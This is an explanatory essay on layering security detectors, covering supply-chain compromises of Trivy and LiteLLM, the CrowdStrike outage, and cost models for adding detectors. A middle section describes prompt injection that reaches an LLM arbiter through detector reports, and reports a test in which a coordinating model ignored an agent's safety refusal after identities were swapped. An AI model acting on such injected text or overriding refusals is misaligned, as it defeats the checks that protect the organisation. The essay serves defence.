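An attacker who can change a detector before its users install it doesn't need to find a flaw in how it reads files. Developers use Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, to look for known flaws in their software. It often runs in a build system, which automatically tests, packages and publishes new versions of the software. These systems often contain the passwords and access tokens needed for publishing.

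According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attack began in late February 2026, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, so developers who requested an older version by its label received malicious code.

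The team contained that attack in about three hours, though Aqua Security warns that some users could have received the altered component until early the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions.

The malicious code collected passwords, keys and tokens and sent them to the attackers. It also ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. Comparing Trivy's verdicts with those of other scanners would not have revealed the theft, because it didn't affect the verdicts.

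LiteLLM, a gateway that lets a program send requests to language models from many companies, was one of the projects that used Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain how they believe the attackers got in. Their build system didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, so it ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared an environment that contained long-lived publishing credentials, which Trivy could read.

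On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry for Python software. These versions also stole credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) likewise traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. It counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the releases. One organisation's build system may download the same package many times, so the number of downloads isn't the number of victims. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a sho​rter period of availability, about 40 minutes.

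A gateway like LiteLLM is a convenient way to run detectors on models from several companies. The gateway holds the access keys for all of them, receives every item and passes back every verdict, so an attacker who controls it could alter all the verdicts, no matter how different the models are. The notices from LiteLLM and PyPI report stolen credentials but no altered model answers.

The same campaign reached other security tools. Akamai reports that the attack pattern appeared in GitHub components for two products from Checkmarx, another security company, a few days after it appeared in Trivy. Datadog Security Labs lists Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM as parts of one campaign. A company that had installed both Trivy and a Checkmarx scanner for diversity could have received malicious code from both within days.

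Stolen credentials can make a second compromise much more likely than the first, so figures that assume independent compromises can greatly understate the chance of losing a majority of detectors. In the extreme case, attackers can reach all five detectors only through one shared supplier. If that supplier has a 2% yearly chance of compromise, the chance of losing at least one detector is only 2%, but any compromise affects all five. The chance of losing a majority is therefore also 2%, instead of 0.008% if compromises were independent.

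Several defences could have stopped this chain of attacks. A build system can identify the code it expects by a cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone alters the code. This is safer than a version label, which someone can point at different code. LiteLLM's ready-made Docker package used fixed versions of its dependencies, and LiteLLM says the attack didn't affect customers who ran it. Aqua Security found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial version of Trivy, which it builds in a separate environment and updates only after a delay and a security review.

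PyPI also recommends short-lived publishing credentials, which are of little use to someone who steals them and waits. It further suggests waiting perhaps three days before installing a new release. That delay would have outlasted this attack and another on the package telnyx, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. But the delay works only if someone else discovers the problem in that time, and it also holds up urgent security fixes unless the company makes an exception for them.

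### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A supplier can also cause serious damage by accident. CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program for company computers, and part of it runs in the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon's detection rules, and Windows computers that received it began to crash.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of rule expected 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it, and CrowdStrike's tests also accepted anything there. A rule in the July update required a specific match in that position. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its data, and because this happened in the kernel, the whole computer crashed.

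Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The consequences were much wider because many critical services used CrowdStrike. Channel Dive lists airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services among the organisations affected. About 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

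The same fault would have caused less damage in a less privileged program, and a more gradual release would have crashed fewer computers. The failure was not an attack, and CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that nobody could have used the flaw to take control of a computer. An attacker who controlled such an update channel might be able to do much worse than crash the machines.

Running a second detector on each computer would not have helped, because the crash would have stopped that one too. Suppose each of two products has a small chance q of a failure that crashes every computer it runs on. If the company installs both products everywhere, its chance of losing all its computers is about 2q. If it installs one product on half of its computers and the other on the rest, it has about a 2q chance of losing half and only a q² chance of losing them all, provided that the failures are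 independent. But each computer then has no second detector to help catch threats. The company can't get the full benefit of both arrangements if every detector can crash its host.

After the failure, CrowdStrike introduced staged updates for its detection rules. A small group of computers receives a new rule first, and CrowdStrike extends it to larger groups only if no problems appear. Customers can now choose when and where to install these updates. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft requires the security companies in its Windows partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. Staging works well for catching a fault like this one, which crashed computers quickly and visibly. It might not reveal malicious code like that found in Trivy, because the scanner kept working normally.

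### The component that collects the verdicts

Even when the detectors are very different, a collector has to combine their verdicts, and an attacker who controls the collector controls the decision. The attacker can discard alarms, raise the threshold so high that no group of detectors can reach it, or approve items without using the detectors. If the collector has a 2% yearly chance of compromise, as each detector does, the chance that an attacker can dictate decisions rises from 0.008% to about 2.01% for five detectors that can only vote, and adding more detectors can't bring it below 2%.

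If the arbiter that combines the verdicts is a language model, an attacker may be able to influence it without breaking into any software. Suppose someone submits an add-on that falsely states that the security team has approved it. An uncompromised detector quotes the statement in its report as a reason for suspicion. The arbiter then reads the attacker's words as part of a report from a trusted source. An arbiter that reads descriptions of the item, as ClawHub's does, may encounter such text even if no detector quotes it.

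The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that trusting messages between agents can let one failure spread to the whole system. It cites earlier work in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) adds that injected instructions can persist through several handovers. So even detectors that run on different models could pass the same harmful sentence to the one model that makes the final decision.

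Fixed-format outputs close this channel. If each of three detectors can return only "malicious", "suspicious" or "clean", the arbiter can receive just 27 combinations, none of which contains a sentence written by the attacker. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) develops the idea by restricting the kinds of data that one model can pass to another. However, a deceived detector can still return "clean", and the arbiter no longer sees the detectors' reasons. The protection disappears if the format includes a free-text field for comments.

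The collector also needs to know which detector sent each verdict. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which, after the test swapped the displayed identities of two agents, a coordinating model disregarded one agent's safety refusal and acted on the other's approval. A detector can prove that a verdict is its own by signing it with a secret key. The signature should also cover the item and the time, or an attacker could attach an old "clean" verdict to a new file. Signing would also expose any change a gateway made to the verdict after the detector signed it.

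But a signature proves only who sent a verdict. An attacker who controls a detector and its key can sign false verdicts, and a coordinator can still ignore a correctly signed refusal. In that run, a program that treated any refusal as final would have stopped the action, whatever names the agents displayed.

Such a program can be short, ordinary code that checks signatures, counts verdicts and applies a threshold. It doesn't follow instructions in text, and people can read all of it and test every combination of verdicts. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that without a quorum, one compromised agent can decide the outcome. Code can enforce a quorum every time, whereas a language model instructed to enforce one may fail to do so.

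A collector can fail even if it doesn't use AI. The CrowdStrike fault was in a conventional pattern-matching program, and several layers of tests missed it. The collector should therefore be small and separate from the detectors, and few people should be able to change its threshold. The system that carries out the decision should act only with the collector's approval, or an attacker could bypass the collector.

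A company can keep an arbiter and limit the harm it can do by letting it add alarms but not remove them. Text that fools the arbiter could then cause false alarms, but it couldn't cancel another detector's warning. This would also stop the arbiter from clearing false alarms. On ClawHub, people would have to review the flagged skills that the arbiter now clears, or the registry would have to treat them as suspicious.

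### Evidence for the defences and their costs

Some of these defences have worked in real attacks, but most of the evidence comes from individual incidents, after which companies adopted measures they thought would have helped. The table separates that evidence from recommendations and experiments:

| Weakness | Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile file takes over a detector | Isolation of the scanning program | Ormandy recommends it but reports no test |
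| A compromised detector reaches credentials or the whole computer | Least privilege, including short-lived credentials | LiteLLM began adopting short-lived credentials after the attack; Windows changes are in progress |
| A supplier distributes malicious code | Fixed versions and a delay before updating | LiteLLM's package with fixed versions escaped the March attack |
| A supplier distributes a faulty update | Staged updates | CrowdStrike adopted them after the 2024 failure, without publishing a controlled comparison |
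| Someone forges or alters a verdict | Signed verdicts | A recommendation; LiteLLM now signs its Docker packages, which is a different use |
| A verdict contains instructions | Fixed-format outputs | A design argument, with indirect support from Zanolini's test |
| An attacker deceives the arbiter | A simple non-AI collector | Zanolini tested fixed rules under attack, but didn't compare them with an AI arbiter |

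Zanolini's test supports fixed-format outputs only indirectly, because he disarmed the planted notes by hiding free text from the detectors, not from a collector that receives their outputs.

Applying least privilege to a detector limits the damage from a compromise but can raise its missed-threat rate. This tradeoff is especially clear in Windows. Microsoft (2025) announced an early test of a system that would let antivirus programs run outside the kernel, where a crash does less damage. Channel Dive describes the work as still in its early stages, with no public completion date. In the kernel, a security program can examine a new process and stop it before it does anything. Outside the kernel, the program is notified only after the process has started, which may be too late if the process is brief. It also has access to less of the system and has no more power than the malware it is meant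 to stop, so the malware has a better chance of shutting it down.

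## When another detector is worth adding

Each new detector brings false alarms, running costs and another way in for an attacker. A company can set these costs against the losses the detector would prevent. Adding it pays if:

threats newly caught × loss per missed threat > extra false alarms × cost of each + running costs + expected cost of the detector's own compromise

The last term is the chance of a compromise multiplied by the loss it would cause.

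The first half of this formula is more than twenty years old. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that error rates alone can't show which detector is best, because the answer also depends on the base rate and on how much each kind of error costs. With b as the base rate and C as the loss from a missed threat divided by the cost of a false alarm, they give the expected cost per event, measured in false alarms, as:

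expected cost = (1 − b)f + Cbm

Calculating this with and without the extra detector and subtracting the results gives the newly caught threats and extra false alarms in the decision formula. Ulvila and Gaffney leave out running costs and the possibility that a detector is compromised.

They based their illustration on a 1998 test sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 43 attacks were hidden among 660,000 network sessions in a day. They assumed that a missed attack costs 500 times as much as a false alarm and that detectors err independently. Their better detector catches 72% of attacks. The table gives the daily totals that follow from their error rates when an alarm from either detector counts:

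| Detectors | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detector alone | 12.0 | 99 | 6,100 |
| With a second, equally good one | 3.4 | 198 | 1,900 |
| With a weaker one | 6.0 | 495 | 3,500 |
| With one that never raises a false alarm but catches only 30% | 8.4 | 99 | 4,300 |

The weaker detector is worse than the better one on both kinds of error, yet adding it cuts the total cost by more than 40%. It adds about 396 false alarms, but catching just one of the 12 attacks that the better detector misses would make up for them. It would therefore be worth adding even if the two detectors' errors overlapped heavily. Ulvila and Gaffney conclude that any detector that isn't worthless is better used in combination. That is easier to accept when detectors cost nothing to run and false alarms are this rare. The better detector wrongly flags about 0.015%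 of harmless sessions, compared with 1% for the detectors in the running example.

### From one detector to three

Suppose each false alarm costs the company $5 of someone's time. If errors are independent, moving from one of its original detectors to three under the any-alarm rule catches 9.9 more threats a day and adds 19,699 false alarms. Those alarms cost about $98,500 a day, so the move breaks even when a missed threat costs about $9,950, not counting running costs or the risk that a detector is compromised.

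Shared errors change the amounts but not necessarily the break-even point:

| Which errors are shared (correlation 0.39) | Extra threats caught | Extra false alarms | Break-even loss per missed threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | 9.9 | 19,699 | $9,950 |
| Both kinds | 6.04 | 12,016 | $9,950 |
| Misses only | 6.04 | 19,699 | $16,300 |
| False alarms only | 9.9 | 12,016 | $6,070 |

When the detectors share both misses and false alarms, all three act as one on 39% of events. On those events the two extra detectors catch nothing new and raise no new false alarms, so the extra detections and extra false alarms shrink in the same proportion. This follows from the simple model used earlier, and real detectors may behave differently. The 39% figure comes from Kohli's language-model judges, whose errors were not divided into misses and false alarms.

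Shared errors reduce the benefit of extra detectors but not their running costs, so those costs can decide whether the detectors are worth adding. If the two extra detectors are language models that cost one cent per event, they cost $20,000 a day to run. If each also has a 2% yearly chance of a compromise that would cost $10 million, that adds about $1,100 a day. The break-even loss per missed threat rises to about $12,100 with independent errors and $13,400 when both kinds of error are shared. At $13,000 per missed threat, the company would gain about $9,100 a day with independent errors and lose about $2,700 a day with shared ones. If the detectors had administrator rights, so that a compromise would cost $500 million, the risk of compromise alone would cost about $55,000 a day.

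The break-even figure of $9,950 is also an average over two very different purchases. The second detector breaks even at about $5,500 per missed threat and the third at about $54,400. A company that loses $20,000 per missed threat should therefore stop at two detectors if it uses the any-alarm rule.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, detecting when the kind of text reaching a safety classifier has changed. The best single detector caught 46 of 49 changes, the best pair caught 48, and adding a third caught no more. This is a small test, but adding a detector can't reduce false alarms under the any-alarm rule, so the third had no benefit to offset any false alarms it added.

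Changing the rule can matter more than adding detectors. With three detectors under the 2-of-3 rule, the company catches 7.2 more threats than with one detector and has about 9,700 fewer false alarms. This saves about $48,500 a day in alarm costs alone, or about $29,600 if the detectors share both kinds of error. The two extra detectors then pay for themselves however little a missed threat costs, as long as running them and the risk of compromise cost less than these savings.

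### Choosing the rule by the stakes

Which rule is cheapest depends on how many times worse a missed threat is than a false alarm. The earlier comparison covered only three counting rules. Ulvila and Gaffney add two options that are easy to forget, ignoring the detectors entirely and treating every event as an attack. For the company's three detectors, the cheapest choice at each ratio is:

| Policy | Independent errors | Both kinds of error shared |
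|---|---|---|
| Never act automatically | below 0.014 | below 43 |
| Unanimity | 0.014 to 12 | never cheapest |
| 2-of-3 | 12 to 10,900 | 43 to 10,900 |
| Any-alarm | 10,900 to 9.7 million | 10,900 to 247,000 |
| Stop every event | above 9.7 million | above 247,000 |

When attacks are more common or more damaging, it makes sense to respond on weaker evidence. In Ulvila and Gaffney's example with two equally good detectors, it is best to require both alarms when fewer than one session in 400,000 is an attack. Between that rate and one in 40, an alarm from either detector is enough. Above one in 40, it is best to treat every session as hostile.

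A false alarm costs little when the block is reversible. If holding a payment for a few minutes costs 10 cents, the any-alarm rule is the cheapest of these policies once a missed threat costs more than about $1,090. If a false alarm costs $5, that threshold rises to $54,400. The company can therefore apply different rules to the same verdicts, holding a payment after one alarm but freezing an account only after two.

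For automatic shutdowns, however, the best policy depends on whether the detectors' errors are independent. Suppose that taking a server offline needlessly costs $1,000 and missing a threat costs $10,000. If errors are independent, the cheapest rule is to require all the detectors to agree, which causes about one needless shutdown a day. If errors are shared, the same rule causes about 3,900 a day, and the company would do better not to shut servers down automatically. Because nearly all its traffic is harmless, the company can find out which case applies by having people check a sample of ordinary events and measuring how often the detectors raise false alarms together. Shared misses are much harder to measure because known threats are scarce.

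That difficulty is worst for catastrophic attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) point out in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that data on large numbers of vandals may support a forecast, but statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. They still favour explicit probabilities, understood as degrees of belief, because a rough model can show that one design is better than another over a wide range of assumptions.

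One way to do this is to work out how likely the attack would have to be. Suppose the company fears a single attack that would cost $10 billion and wants to know whether that alone justifies the two extra detectors under the any-alarm rule. The detectors cost about $44 million a year, including false alarms and the running and compromise costs above. If they raise the chance of catching the attack from 90% to 99.9%, they pay for themselves when the attack has at least a 4.4% chance of happening in a given year. If the detectors share both kinds of error, the threshold is 4.9%. People who can't estimate the probability may still be able to say whether it is above or below 5%.

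The calculation is much more sensitive to how well the detectors would work against that attacker. If someone who can evade the first detector can nearly always evade the other two, and adding those two raises the chance of a catch by only one percentage point, the attack would need a 44% chance of happening each year to justify adding them. Nobody knows these miss rates for a rogue AI. When the possible loss is so large that, according to the table, every event should be stopped, it is usually sensible to stop approving that kind of action automatically, for example by requiring a person to authorise any payment above a certain size.

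### A few unlike detectors or one good one

Littlewood and Strigini argue for diversity with a formula for two detectors. The share of threats that both miss equals the product of their miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how far the threats that are hard for one are also hard for the other. If the covariance is negative, the pair misses fewer threats than two independent detectors with the same miss rates would. A designer can aim for this by choosing a second detector that is strong where the first is weak, an approach they call tailored diversity.

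For example, suppose that half of the company's 100 daily threats are hostile files and half are hostile text. Its current detector misses 2% of the files and 18% of the text, or 10% overall. If misses are independent within each type, three possible partners give these results:

| Second detector | Files it misses | Text it misses | Misses overall | Threats both miss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
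| Same strengths | 2% | 18% | 10% | 1.64 |
| Opposite strengths | 18% | 2% | 10% | 0.36 |
| Opposite strengths but weaker | 30% | 2% | 16% | 0.48 |

Two independent detectors with 10% miss rates would both miss the same threat once a day. The weaker detector, which misses 16% of threats on its own, is a much better addition than the one with the same strengths as the existing detector. Littlewood and Strigini therefore warn against simply buying the two detectors with the best individual scores, and ask testers to publish results for each type of attack rather than one average.

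Their evidence comes mainly from research on reliability. When separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than independence would predict, but combinations of programs were still much more reliable on average than single ones. In an experiment on different methods of finding software faults, the combination did better than independence would predict. The closest match among the detector tests described earlier is Gosmar and Dahl's pair of checks for text patterns and behaviour, which together caught all 50 hostile conversations but also raised many false alarms.

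Critics of this approach can object that few people who combine detectors check whether the detectors make different errors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports this about work on safeguards for language models, and adds that even when diversity is measured, it predicts a group's accuracy imperfectly. An attacker may also find a weakness shared by every detector and defeat the whole group with the effort needed to defeat one.

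The case for one strong system rests on comparisons between a group and its best single member. Kohli's panel of nine judges did not beat its best judge by any meaningful margin. Removing a single judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases, with the largest gain, 1.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6), coming from the removal of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first five judges supplied about 90% of the panel's effective votes. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that a better prompt for one competent model more than tripled its detection rate, while adding a model from another family didn't help. But it also notes a study in which groups did beat their single members.

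It makes sense to try better thresholds before adding a new detector. In the company's example, the second detector adds about 1,100 false alarms for each extra threat it catches. If lowering the first detector's threshold adds fewer per extra threat, it is the better option, and it involves no new supplier. In Gosmar and Dahl's test of Qwen3, lowering the threshold caught more attacks than adding two detectors did, with fewer false alarms.

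A fair comparison gives both designs the same number of false alarms. To match one detector's current false-alarm rate of 1%, three detectors under the any-alarm rule would each need a stricter threshold, with a rate of about 0.33%. Each would then miss more threats, but the group would still beat the single detector if each missed fewer than 46% of them. If the detectors tend to raise the same false alarms and miss the same threats, each could have a false-alarm rate of 0.45% but would have to miss fewer than about 24% of threats. Three detectors can therefore be worse than one with the same number of false alarms, and a company can't tell whether three would be better without testing its own detectors at the stricter thresholds.

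Choosing the one strong system is hard. In Kohli's tests, Qwen3-32B was the best judge on one set of sentence problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on another. The detector that did best on last year's attacks may not be the best on this year's, and an update can make a good detector suddenly worse. Kohli's results are good evidence against adding a tenth language-model judge, but they are little evidence either way on whether to add a file scanner to a language model.

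Kohli's own calculation suggests using detectors that differ from one another rather than a single one. If the correlation between judges stays at 0.39, adding more of them can never yield more than about 2.6 effective votes, but cutting it to 0.20 would raise the nine judges from 2.2 effective votes to 3.5. Models from different developers shared almost as many errors as models from the same developer, so a company that wants to lower the correlation probably has to change what its detectors examine or how they work.

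### Adding a model, a source or a rule engine

Zanolini's payment study lets us compare those changes directly. A second model that reads the same invoice is little help against a forged invoice, because the forgery tends to fool both. A rule that required approvals from two different model families, whatever they had read, let through 31% of frauds, while a rule that required approvals from two different sources let through 0.1%.

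Adding a second source is therefore better than adding another model when forgery is the main danger and a second record exists. Zanolini expects the same result for refunds, changes of bank details and requests for access, which people can also check against records the requester doesn't control, but he tested only one kind of synthetic payment. If no second record exists, another model may still catch the first model's ordinary reading mistakes.

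Planted text can't sway a fixed rule engine, which is how it protected the group of twelve detectors from the note that had defeated them. A rule engine can also add little cost in the decision formula. Suppose the company adds one that catches 30% of threats, independently of its first detector, and never raises a false alarm. It would catch three more threats a day at almost no cost. A second ordinary detector would catch nine more, but it would add $49,500 in false alarms and, if it is a language model, perhaps $10,000 in running costs. The rule engine is the better buy unless a missed threat costs more than about $9,900.

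The 30% follows Ulvila and Gaffney's assumption about a method of program analysis whose detection rate was unknown. The method's developers said that it eliminated false alarms, but a real rule engine will raise some if its records are out of date. It will also miss a payment that matches every field but shouldn't be made, such as a duplicate or a payment to a supplier the company has stopped using, unless someone has written a rule to catch it. A model could catch such a payment if it had access to the payment history and the current list of suppliers.
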